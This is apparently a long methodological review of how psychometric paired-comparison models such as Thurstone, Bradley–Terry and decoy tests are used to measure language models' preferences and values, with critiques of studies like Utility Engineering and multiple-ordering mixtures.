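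Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The distance between a model's nine AMCEs and the human ones fell by about 21 per cent for each tenfold increase in size, and size explained half of the variation between models. Models that reason before answering were closer to people, mainly if they were small. The fitted coefficients imply that their distance was about 30 per cent shorter at 1 billion parameters, but only 9 per cent at 100 billion. Release date made no clear difference once size was taken into account, though nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

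The distance doesn't show how a model differs from people. If the human effect of an attribute is 20 points, a model that ignores the attribute is as far from people as a model with an effect of 40 points. A short distance isn't necessarily desirable, because people in the original experiment slightly favoured saving women, which conflicts with the norms of equal treatment that Takemoto cited in 2023.

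### Adapting the safeguards

| Safeguard | What carries over | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Random attributes | Separates the effect of one attribute from another | Pictures may have to become text |
| Reversed order | Reveals a habit of choosing one position | The same model can see every pair in both orders |
| Dominated option | Reveals choices that ignore the content | A failure casts doubt on all the answers, not just one person's |
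| Held-back tasks | Test whether the estimates predict other choices | Predictions have to beat order alone |
| Repeated tasks | Measure consistency | The model starts afresh, so memory can't make its answers agree |
| Clustering by respondent | Allows for links between one persona's answers | All the personas share a model, so other models need testing too |

Missing answers also need a different interpretation. People may leave a question blank because they can't decide, but a model may refuse because of its training. In Takemoto's 2023 study, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave a usable answer about 80 per cent of the time, and the 13-billion version almost never did. Asking models for reasons is also less informative than asking people. PaLM 2 often justified a choice by saying that fewer people would die, even when the two groups were the same size.

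Models recognizing the questionnaire is a much bigger problem than people recognizing it, because a model's training data may include the published study. Hung and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the agreement in the immigration experiment, and they treat their results as an upper limit on how well these models would do with an unpublished survey.

Takemoto argues that memorising answers can't explain the Moral Machine results, because randomly combining nine attributes produces scenarios that are unlikely to appear in any training data. This makes recall of particular answers unlikely, but a model that has learned the headline findings, such as the preference for saving the young, could apply them to any new scenario.

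Hung and colleagues suggest running the model alongside a new human experiment, before anyone publishes the results. This would test whether the model can substitute for human respondents whose answers weren't in its training data. It wouldn't show whether the model's choices reflect its own tendencies, because the model could still answer a new survey using what it learned about human preferences in training. Testing that requires a task in which the model must act on the same trade-off instead of answering a questionnaire.

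## Thurstone's model fitted to a language model's choices, 2025 and 2026

Thurstone's method, unlike conjoint analysis, works for options that have no attributes in common, such as receiving a kayak and a fall in global poverty. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied it to language models' choices between such outcomes and concluded that the models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released the paper in February 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year.

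### From 500 outcomes to 1,000 parameters

The experiment used 500 short written outcomes. Some concerned the respondent ("You receive a kayak.") and others the world ("Global poverty rates decline by 10%."). Each prompt contained two outcomes labeled A and B, the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to reply with only the letter. Mazeika and colleagues sampled 20 answers for each pair at a temperature of 1, ten with the outcomes in each order.

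There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. To save queries, the team asked about roughly 2N log₂ N pairs for N outcomes, or 8,965 pairs, 7 per cent of the total. They started with random pairs in which every outcome appeared twice, and fitted Thurstone's model. In each later round they added up to 500 pairs, mostly of outcomes with similar fitted values and few comparisons so far. They held out other randomly chosen pairs to test the predictions.

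For each outcome they fitted a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

where Φ is the share of the normal curve below a given value. This is Thurstone's Case III, rearranged to give the share instead of the distance. It has 1,000 parameters, and it assumes that the impressions of any two outcomes are normal and have zero correlation.

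### What held-out accuracy can test

Mazeika and colleagues judge how well the model fits mainly by its accuracy on the held-out pairs. A prediction is correct if the outcome with the higher mean was chosen in most of the 20 answers.

In the formula, P is above one half whenever μ_x is above μ_y, whatever the standard deviations are. The accuracy therefore measures only whether the means are in the right order. If the equation predicts a share of 95 per cent and the observed share is 55 per cent, the prediction still counts as correct. Thurstone reported the average error in percentage points, so he would have recorded an error of 40 points.

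This leaves the normal curve and the zero correlation untested, and zero correlation is doubtful when some outcomes resemble each other. Suppose a model always picks $5,000 over $4,000, and a horse with a saddle over a horse without one, but splits its answers almost evenly whenever it chooses between one of the sums and one of the horses. Case III can't reproduce this pattern. The first two choices require dispersions that are small compared with the gaps between the two sums and between the two horses, and at least one choice between money and a horse would then be lopsided too. Correlated impressions could explain the pattern, but accuracy alone can't distinguish it from a few ordinary near-ties.

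A separate experiment on lotteries gives some evidence about the distances between fitted values. If the values behave like expected utilities, an even chance of $100 or nothing should have a value halfway between the values of $100 and nothing. An order alone would place the lottery somewhere between its two prizes, but not necessarily halfway. The average error in the expected-utility predictions fell as models became more capable.

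### A random chooser and a coarse one

The team compared GPT-4o with a program that answers A or B at random. Average confidence is the share of answers that went to the more popular outcome in each pair, averaged over all pairs.

| Measure | Random chooser | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | 33% | 2.5% |

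The random chooser's confidence is above 50 per cent because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues give the chance of a cycle as a logarithm, which the table converts to a percentage. They report that this chance falls below 1 per cent in the largest models, so GPT-4o, at 2.5 per cent, isn't among the most consistent by this measure.

This baseline improves on the fit index that Revelle criticised, which gives random answers a nearly perfect score. But few people would expect GPT-4o to answer at random. A more demanding comparison is with a respondent who sorts the outcomes into six equally large grades, always picks the higher grade, and tosses a coin when the grades are the same. Five sixths of the pairs would contain two different grades, so this respondent would score about 92 per cent for accuracy and 93 per cent for confidence. Fewer than 1 per cent of triples would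 form a cycle.

Such a respondent orders outcomes consistently but very coarsely. A coarse order is enough to settle many pairs, because the 500 outcomes include both an asteroid causing global devastation and a gift of $500,000. Measuring accuracy separately for pairs of outcomes with similar fitted values would show how much finer GPT-4o's order is.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that coherence rises with scale. Their main text counts 18 open and 5 proprietary models, although an appendix lists 28 open ones. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and these scores had a correlation of 0.76 with held-out accuracy. Both measures require the model to read labelled options and reply with the letter of the one it selects. A small model that does this badly will score low on both, so its incoherent answers aren't good evidence that it lacks an order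 of preference.

### Changing the wording and the order

The team tested whether the fitted values depend on how the question is asked. They translated the prompts into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question and replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue. They also put the questions after long software engineering tasks. The fitted means for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated with the originals. Changing the sampling temperature made almost no difference, with correlations above 0.99.

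A correlation doesn't change if every value doubles, so these checks can't detect a change in the error scale. They are also a weak test of close comparisons, because a list that runs from disasters to large gifts can produce a high correlation even if many neighbouring outcomes swap places.

The fitted values can, however, depend heavily on the role that the prompt assigns. When the team told a model to answer as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump, the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.13. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model's preferences and utilities change with its deployment context.

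The order of the options caused more trouble because it sometimes determined the choice. Given $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A whichever the prompt listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret answering A in both orders as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. In support, they show that averaging over both orders improved held-out accuracy for a wide range of models.

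Averaging would also help if the habit were simply a bias, so that improvement doesn't establish indifference. Suppose a model would choose the car 73 per cent of the time (log-odds of 1) if order had no effect, and that a bias adds 4 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. It would then choose the car 99 per cent of the time when the car comes first and 5 per cent when it comes second. These average to 52 per cent, which makes a clear preference look like near-indifference. The example with the car and the money shows that large differences in value can overcome the habit, but the habit may still hide smaller preferences.

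### Whether coherent answers amount to values

When Mazeika and colleagues say that a model has values "in a meaningful sense", they mean that a utility function describes its preferences well. They reject the view that the model's answers are only scattered biases copied from training data. As further evidence, they trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's fitted value from the model's internal activity. The probes did little better than chance in small models but nearly matched the directly fitted values in large ones.

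Discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong, Olli Järviniemi objected to using such fits to predict what a model would do. The paper describes GPT-4o as willing to trade lives in one country for lives in another at a certain rate. A reader might take this to predict how the model would advise in a military conflict or compare charities. Järviniemi thought that answers to forced-choice questions, followed by two rounds of curve fitting, were very little evidence for such predictions. He suggested putting the model in simulated situations like these and varying the nationalities.

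The paper includes an experiment with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility. This partly answers the objection, since the model isn't limited to choosing between two letters, but the questions are still hypothetical.

The prompt is also ambiguous because, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge, each outcome is an observation relative to a background that the prompt doesn't state. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured, for example, might put little value on the news that it has been cured. They found little distortion from this in practice, but said that models' utilities aren't perfectly comparable without a shared background.

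Thurstone's method works equally well for judgments that aren't preferences. His respondents could compare the darkness of grey papers without caring which was darker. A language model might similarly answer the question about outcomes by estimating what most people would prefer. Its answers could then be transitive, predictable and easy to read from its internal activity, just as they would be if the preferences were its own in some stronger sense. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping training data is the reason, an explanation that would fit whether the models are reporting their own preferences or estimating other people's.

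### Stereotypes of 98 groups

A study of stereotypes illustrates how well the equation fits judgments. *SCoUT*, by Wu, Li and Xue (AAAI 2026), asked models which of two social groups was higher in warmth, meaning good intentions and trustworthiness, and which was higher in competence. It covered 98 groups, including doctors, criminals and poor white people, and fitted a separate mean and spread for each, as Mazeika and colleagues had done.

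The fitted order predicted 95.8 per cent of held-out pairs for warmth and 95.4 per cent for competence in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Both figures are higher than GPT-4o's 92.0 per cent for outcomes, though the questions and models differ. High accuracy shows that the answers follow an order, but researchers need other evidence to say what the order represents, including whether the Llama model wants doctors to be competent.

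Prompts that asked for reasoning made a large difference to some models. For example, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on warmth rose from 68.8 to 84.4 per cent. Weaker models may therefore appear incoherent partly because they are made to answer immediately.

Thurstone's 1928 nationality study also put social groups on a scale, though it measured preferences. Knowing his students' religious backgrounds helped him suggest why the pairs that included "Jew" fitted badly. A language model has no such background to examine, and its answers may combine the stereotypes of many writers. Case III, unlike Case V, can give a group an unusually wide spread, but neither can represent opinion with two peaks. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which groups fit badly, so Thurstone's practice of examining the errors group by group would be useful here.

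Wu and colleagues also rescaled every model's values to have a standard deviation of 1. This removes the length of the scale, which Thurstone had proposed as a measure of tolerance. The rescaling also undermines one of their arguments for comparisons over direct ratings, that the fitted values are more spread out, because it sets that spread to 1. Better evidence for comparisons is that the model gave more than a third of the groups identical warmth scores when it rated them directly.

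They also found parts of the network from which they could predict the scale values, shifted the activity there, and reported that the generated text changed in the intended direction. This is evidence that the language model uses something related to the scale when it writes, which held-out accuracy alone could not show.

### A teaching scale for GPT-5.1

Experts disagree about what a model should prefer in education. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) worked with a panel of up to 23 experts on 48 principles for teaching with AI. He turned each principle into three scenarios: one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that went against it. GPT-5.1 then compared all 10,296 pairs of the 144 scenarios in German, ten times each, with the order of the two scenarios balanced.

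Only 22 of 10,000 randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, and the fitted values predicted the direction of 92.79 per cent of the pairs. Autenrieth apparently used the same pairs to fit the values, so this figure isn't comparable with held-out accuracy. With 143 pairs for each scenario, reusing the data probably raised the figure only slightly.

The design of the scenarios matters more. A respondent could always prefer following a principle to neutrality, and neutrality to going against it, but otherwise choose at random. A single order would still predict about 84 per cent of its answers, and about 2.7 per cent of triples would form a cycle. GPT-5.1's rate of 0.22 per cent is far lower, which is good evidence for a finer order than these three types. The result is less impressive than a comparison with a purely random respondent suggests, since that respondent would produce cycles in about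 a quarter of triples.

In 74 per cent of pairs, all ten answers favoured the same scenario. Thurstone discarded shares above 97 per cent because they give so little information about how far apart two items are. Autenrieth's lowest value, −9.65 for portraying Western culture as superior, therefore reliably shows that the scenario almost always lost, but its distance below the others depends heavily on the assumed normal curve.

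Autenrieth found that GPT-5.1 mostly agreed with the experts where they agreed with each other, and also took definite positions where they were divided. His example is emotional support. Scenarios on emotional aspects of learning won 60 per cent of their comparisons, the highest rate of any topic, although the experts disagreed about them. But each topic's win rate includes scenarios that go against its principles. A topic can come first because its worst scenarios are relatively mild, so the 60 per cent doesn't show that GPT-5.1 prioritises emotional support. The scale values of individual scenarios are better evidence of its position.

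### Values in chat answers

Forced choices are easy to count, but users rarely ask chatbots to make them. In an interim note on LessWrong, a researcher named Tim fitted a Bradley–Terry model to ordinary chat answers instead. He used an existing set of 43,960 questions that each put two values in tension, such as legal justice and sharing experience. Each answer had scores for how far it expressed the two values, and the value with the higher score counted as the winner. He included a term in the model for questions whose wording favoured one value, much as Boresta and colleagues had included a term for order.

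Accuracy on held-out questions ranged from 62.4 per cent for o4-mini to 88.1 per cent for Grok-4. For GPT-4o it was 63.9 per cent, far below the 92.0 per cent in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment. Some of the gap must come from the harder task, which covered 3,302 values, each appearing in about 27 questions on average. Errors in the scores also add noise. Still, given this gap, we cannot safely assume that a model whose forced choices follow a clear order will express equally orderly values in conversation.

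Tim also tested 20 pairs of values in longer conversations with four of the more predictable models. The rankings predicted better than chance which value a model would express, though less well for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording borderline requests to appeal to a model's highly ranked values did not reduce refusals overall. He suggested that training can instil something like firm rules that override other values.

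### Choosing between tasks

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses paired comparison in its welfare assessments, which examine whether a model might have interests that matter morally. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on their safety and behaviour, includes such an assessment. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to choose between tasks and let it opt out. The model tended to avoid harmful tasks.

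The opt-out supplies a zero point, as it did with the dental appointments. Mazeika and colleagues' prompts had no opt-out, so their scale can't show whether a model prefers receiving a kayak to no change. Opt-out choices need careful interpretation, because a model may be giving a refusal it learned in training.

Anthropic included another welfare assessment in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of part of the card, the company compared 3,600 synthetic tasks in pairs. Ratings of the tasks' helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted the choices of every model tested. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty. It was also the first model to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that allow more independent exploration.

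Difficult tasks may also tend to allow more independence, in which case separate correlations can't show which of the two affects the choice. A conjoint design could vary difficulty and independence separately. Anthropic also trains Claude to be helpful and harmless, so successful training should produce a preference for tasks with those qualities, whether or not the model has any welfare. *Model Welfare*, from the same online summary, mentions a correlation between the stated preferences and readings from probes for emotion concepts. This makes it more likely that the choices are related to the model's internal states, but training could have shaped both.

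The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that training may affect the assessments directly. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* describes Claude Opus 4.7 as responding to welfare questions as if it had been trained on how to answer them. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, he extended this doubt to the model's reports about its own preferences. He wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that the later assessment of that model was broadly similar to those of other recent models. His objection is most serious for interviews, where a model can repeat a learned answer without consequences. Tversky's students had to play one of the gambles they chose. A comparable check would make the model carry out the task it picks, in a setting that doesn't resemble a welfare assessment.

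## What replaces independent respondents and stable noise in a language model

Thurstone wrote his law for one observer who judges each pair hundreds of times, but he had to settle for several hundred students who judged each pair once. A language model can provide the repeated judgments he wanted. If each judgment is made in a fresh call, the model can't copy its earlier answers, and boredom can't shorten the scale, as it may have done in the Mendota study.

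In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) read the probabilities of the two possible answers directly from five models, so they didn't need to repeat their questions. These probabilities have no sampling error, but another prompt may give different ones.

### What a thousand calls measure

A thousand calls with one prompt are independent draws only in a narrow sense, because they all use the same model and wording. If the wording happens to favour option A, that bias affects every call.

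Suppose a model's probability of choosing A averages 0.5 across all reasonable wordings of a question, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a researcher has a budget of 2,000 calls.

| Division of the 2,000 calls | Error from the wordings | Error from the random draws | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 2,000 calls | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.101 |
| 20 wordings, 100 calls each | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.025 |
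| 200 wordings, 10 calls each | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.013 |

Treating the calls as 2,000 separate respondents would give a standard error of 0.011 in every row. For a single wording, the true standard error is about nine times as large. The correction is to cluster the answers by wording, as one would cluster them by patient when each patient completes eight choice tasks.

Eliminating the random draws doesn't help much, because it removes only the smaller error in the table. *Mind the Gap* (2026) used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and describes the resulting rankings as "genuine model propensities rather than artifacts of generation noise". But greedy decoding can make wording matter more, because it turns probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 under two wordings into 0 and 1. The study also averaged over five templates, which is a better safeguard.

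How much wording matters seems to vary. Trhlik and colleagues repeated their experiment on preferences between countries with paraphrased prompts, collecting 63,000 answers from a Llama model for each wording. Paraphrasing the prompt shifted the preferences far less than changing the context did, for example by asking for a news article instead of a Reddit post. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), by contrast, Gemini 2.0 Flash's average preference for Gemini was 0.98, 0.92 and 0.87 in three versions of a test with nearly identical instructions, although other materials may also have differed.

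Using a long list of items doesn't average these errors away. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that a prompt which pushes a model towards the first option when it compares names is likely to do the same for cities, so a single wording can bias every comparison in a study. There is also no known method for choosing a good wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined six features of prompts for models acting as judges, including length, syntax and choice of verb. None of them could be used to pick wordings that consistently made different models' scores agree better.

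The order of the options is easier to deal with, since a researcher can use both orders, but using only one can distort the results. Wasson and colleagues ran 30 sets of moral comparisons in both orders, and in 26 of them, reversing the options changed the ranking or the places where no ranking fitted.

What counts as a respondent therefore depends on the claim. A researcher describing one model under one prompt can treat the calls as the sample. Describing the model more generally requires a sample of wordings and contexts, and describing language models as a class requires a sample of models. Even a dozen models is a small sample, and their training data overlaps, so treating them as independent people would exaggerate the evidence. Averaging their results could also hide a split like the one Thurstone suspected among his students.

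### Temperature and the unit of the scale

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) treats the sampling temperature as the size of the noise in McFadden's logit model. When the answer is one word, the experimenter's choice of temperature therefore sets the unit of the fitted utilities.

If a language model chooses A over B with probability 0.75 at temperature 1, the log-odds are 1.10. They double to 2.20 at temperature 0.5, where the probability is 0.90, and halve to 0.55 at temperature 2, where it is 0.63. In a Bradley–Terry fit, these log-odds are the distances between A and B.

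Every other distance changes by the same factor, so the ratios between distances stay the same. This is why Mazeika and colleagues could find correlations above 0.99 between utilities fitted at different temperatures. It also means a longer scale isn't evidence of stronger preferences unless the temperature was the same.

Two models don't necessarily share the same unit even when they run at the same temperature. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios with stated returns and risks. According to the fitted equations, if one portfolio's expected return were one percentage point higher and the risk term were the same for both, Gemma 4 31B would choose the better portfolio 81 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B would choose it 51 per cent of the time. The two models' coefficients on expected return differ by a factor of about 40, but their estimates of risk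 aversion, which are ratios of coefficients, differ by a factor of less than four.

Other settings can break the logit rule. Many programs offer top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their combined probability reaches a chosen limit, and discards the rest. With a limit of 0.9, a model that gives A a probability of 0.92 will always answer A, so the distance between the options can't be estimated from its answers. Buchanan and Foster turned top-p sampling off.

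Temperature is harder to correct for when a model reasons before it answers, because the setting affects every word of the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning can open in three ways. One has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to B, and the other two have probabilities of 0.3 each and always lead to A. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses A 60 per cent of the time. At 0.5, the odds between the openings become 16 to 9 to 9, and A's share falls to 53 per cent. At 0, the model always takes the most probable opening and so always chooses B. If the model had answered immediately, with the same 60 per cent chance of choosing A at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature would have raised A's share to 69 and then 100 per cent. Converting a reasoning model's fitted utilities from one temperature to another therefore requires information about the paths its reasoning takes.

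### Several orderings in one model

If part of the variation comes from the model's reasoning, its order of preference might change from run to run. Suppose it compares three hotels and considers one randomly chosen criterion in each run.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | B | C |
| Guest rating | B | C | A |
| Distance from the station | C | A | B |

These are the same as the lecturer's three rankings of meeting places. The model chooses A over B in two thirds of runs, B over C in two thirds, and C over A in two thirds, even though every run follows a consistent order.

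Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, proposed that this happens in real models. They gave four tasks of 50 items each to seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice in dilemmas from the Moral Machine, which American city has more people, and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. Only the last two tasks had correct answers. Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in each task, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

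Chawla and colleagues first tested for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a model chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent, strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, so a share of 60 per cent is a shortfall of 20 points. They averaged these shortfalls over triples of items. To find out how large the average would be by chance, they ranked the items by their average share of wins and fitted a curve, of any non-decreasing shape, that predicts each pair's share from the gap between the two items' averages. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve.

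The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. To rule out an effect of mixing prompts, the team repeated the test separately for each combination of wording and order, and the excess remained statistically significant. The typical excess was 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

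Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five orderings. For each answer, the model draws one ordering according to fixed weights. The answer is a coin toss with some probability, and otherwise follows a Bradley–Terry model with that ordering's scores. The fitting method favours a small number of orderings unless the data support more.

The table gives the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. Asterisks mark fits that failed the team's convergence checks.

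| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

For comparison, people's answers to the moral dilemmas gave a figure of 2.6. The largest human ordering, with a weight of 59 per cent, gives priority to children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, gives priority to doctors, executives and people who obey the law. Gemma 4 31B had one ordering, which resembled the largest human one. Its predecessor, Gemma 3 12B, had two, which resembled neither of these human orderings, and the two models' overall rankings were almost unrelated.

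The factual tasks make it difficult to interpret the orderings as values. Denver is the nineteenth largest American city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41 per cent, and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and apply the idea of plural values only to the jokes and moral dilemmas. But the equation is the same in both cases, so finding several orderings in a model's moral choices doesn't show whether it has several sets of values or is confused about those too.

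The figures of 4.9 are also close to the maximum of five. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but was less accurate with five. These two fits may have required more than five orderings, or may have used all five to approximate some other pattern.

Better predictions are stronger evidence than a count of orderings. Chawla and colleagues left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry ordering, with or without coin tosses, and the largest gains were on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The gains on jokes and populations were small or absent, which the team attributes to those tasks having nearly a single ordering. That explanation doesn't fit the table, where five of the seven models have more than one ordering for jokes, so a high count doesn't guarantee a useful improvement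 in prediction.

### What else could produce the pattern

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single utility scale can explain the violations, however noisy it is. Their test supports a narrower conclusion because it assumes that every item has the same noise distribution. Thurstone's Case III lets the amount of noise differ between items, so it can violate strong transitivity even with a single ordering of the items. Chawla and colleagues cite the study by Mazeika and colleagues as an example of the approach they reject, but that study fitted Case III, so the test isn't evidence against it.

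Correlated noise could have the same effect. The moral dilemmas include many similar people, such as the same kind of pedestrian crossing legally or illegally. A model might choose consistently between two such people but less consistently between either of them and someone quite different, as the commuter did with the free newspaper and the car. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate correlated noise from several orderings.

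The table also shows significant violations of strong transitivity for Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas and half-lives, and for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the typical excess was nearly 8 points. In all three cases, the fitted mixture had only one ordering. A single Bradley–Terry ordering can't violate strong transitivity, even with coin tosses added, so something else must explain these violations. Fitting Case III, which allows unequal spreads, to the same answers and comparing its predictions with the mixture's would show whether unequal spreads are enough to explain them.

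*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) gives a more general check of whether choices fit a single scale. The researcher first specifies the curve that converts a difference in scale values into a predicted share of choices, such as the normal curve of Case V or the logistic curve of Bradley–Terry. The researcher then estimates the scale values from half the answers and uses the other half to measure the squared distance between observed and predicted shares.

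Even when the prediction is exactly right, chance alone separates the observed share from the predicted one. With a true share of 50 per cent and ten answers, the root-mean-square error is about 16 percentage points. Makur and Singh subtract this expected error and compare the result with simulated data that fit the model. Their test therefore avoids the problem with Revelle's index, which random answers could push close to 1. It also uses the shares themselves, whereas the accuracy figures for GPT-4o measured only whether the model predicted the winning option.

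They applied the test to a public leaderboard on which people vote between the answers of two chatbots. Both curves fitted well when the data covered only a few of the most frequently compared chatbots. With 21 chatbots, about 60 per cent of random splits of the data gave a result above the threshold for rejecting the statistical model. The test would also work for choices made by language models rather than by people, but it would still assume identically distributed noise. A habit of choosing the first option could also cause a rejection, so the test can show that Case V fails but not why.

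Cycles are more informative than violations of the strong form. Under Thurstone's full law, the option with the higher scale value wins more than half the time, whatever the spreads and correlations, so cycles are impossible. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) lists Thurstone's model among several in which a single scale predicts which option wins more often, but the gap between the options on that scale doesn't determine how often it wins. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) provides a new test for whether choices are free of cycles.

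Wasson and colleagues tested for both cycles and mixtures. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairs of one-sentence descriptions and asked which was morally worse. Each described a violation of one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others' physical wellbeing. The five models, six levels of severity and two presentation orders produced 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities.

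A single ordering predicted the more probable answer for every pair in 36 of the 60 sets. The other 24 each contained at least one cycle, which Thurstone's law can't explain. The team then checked whether any weighted mixture of the 5,040 possible orderings of seven principles could reproduce the exact probabilities, and found one for only 13 sets.

A mixture of orderings is still a random utility model in the general sense, so evidence for a mixture counts against stable, independent noise but not against random utility. The other 47 sets count against both random utility and the idea that a model merely switches between consistent orderings.

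But that number exaggerates how badly the models fail, because even the slightest violation counts when the probabilities are exact. If a model chooses A over B and B over C with a probability of 0.99 each, it must choose A over C with a probability of at least 0.98, so 0.97 counts as a failure. Each set also used only one order of presentation, and a tendency to choose the first situation can create or hide a cycle. The models answered without any reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

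When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests. Gemini passed the mixture test on the averages after failing it on every separate set. This can happen because opposite errors cancel when averaged. For example, a model might choose A over B and B over C with a probability of 0.9 but A over C with a probability of only 0.3 in one set, and have the reverse probabilities (0.1, 0.1 and 0.7) in another. No mixture of orderings fits either set, but the averages are all 0.5, which a mixture can fit. Borg similarly found that his students had a smooth scale as a group, but many of them didn't share it.

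Chawla and colleagues also pooled all the wordings and both orders when fitting their mixtures. They checked each wording separately only for the transitivity test, so some of the fitted orderings could reflect differences between prompts. This is a particular concern for Qwen 2.5 14B, which answers without reasoning first. Within one prompt, the randomness in its answers comes from sampling the token, and there is no earlier step where it could have settled on an ordering.

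Fresh calls make the question harder to resolve because Birnbaum's method of telling transitive respondents from intransitive ones needs the choices from each round, and each call answers only one pair. The researcher could ask about A and B, B and C, and A and C in the same conversation, but the model would see its earlier answers and might match its new answers to them. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for independent signs of the orderings in the model's written reasoning or internal activity. For the hotels, the researcher could sort the runs by whether the reasoning discussed price, rating or distance, and check whether the cycle disappears within each group.

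## Added options and decoys in language model choices

Researchers usually fit a language model's utilities to its choices between two options. These choices can't test the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because the prompt never lists a third option. But Luce's formula can be used to predict choices from longer lists only if IIA holds.

Language models can violate IIA because the prompt contains all the options, and the model processes the whole prompt before it scores the letters A, B and C. The description of C can therefore change the scores for A and B, even though the formula that turns scores into probabilities satisfies IIA when the scores are fixed.

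A program that scores each option in a separate prompt, then divides each score by the sum of the scores, satisfies IIA by construction. But it has the red bus/blue bus problem, because adding a copy of B would take probability from A as well as from B.

### Decoys in models from 2020 to 2023

In an early experiment, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) asked language models to choose between products described by a price and a quality rating. The products were frying pans, phones, cars and properties. Some prompts added a decoy for one of the two products, the target. The bias score is the share of prompts in which the model chose the target with a decoy present, minus the share without one. A clearly positive score violates regularity.

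| Model | More expensive product as target | Cheaper product as target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-003, tuned | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5, tuned | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, tuned | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4, tuned | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Itzhak and colleagues concluded that training models to follow instructions introduces or amplifies human-like biases. The decoy results support this only in part. GPT-3 DaVinci chose the last option almost every time. Averaged over all possible orders, always choosing the last option would give the target half the choices when there are two options and a third when there are three, for a score of −0.17. Some of the rise after tuning may therefore show only that the model's choices had begun to depend on the products. Flan-T5's score of −0.18 is also hard to interpret, because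 the model already chose the more expensive product nearly every time without a decoy, which left the score little room to rise.

GPT-4's score of 0.38 is much stronger evidence. The prompt in that test included an unrelated example question because GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose without one.

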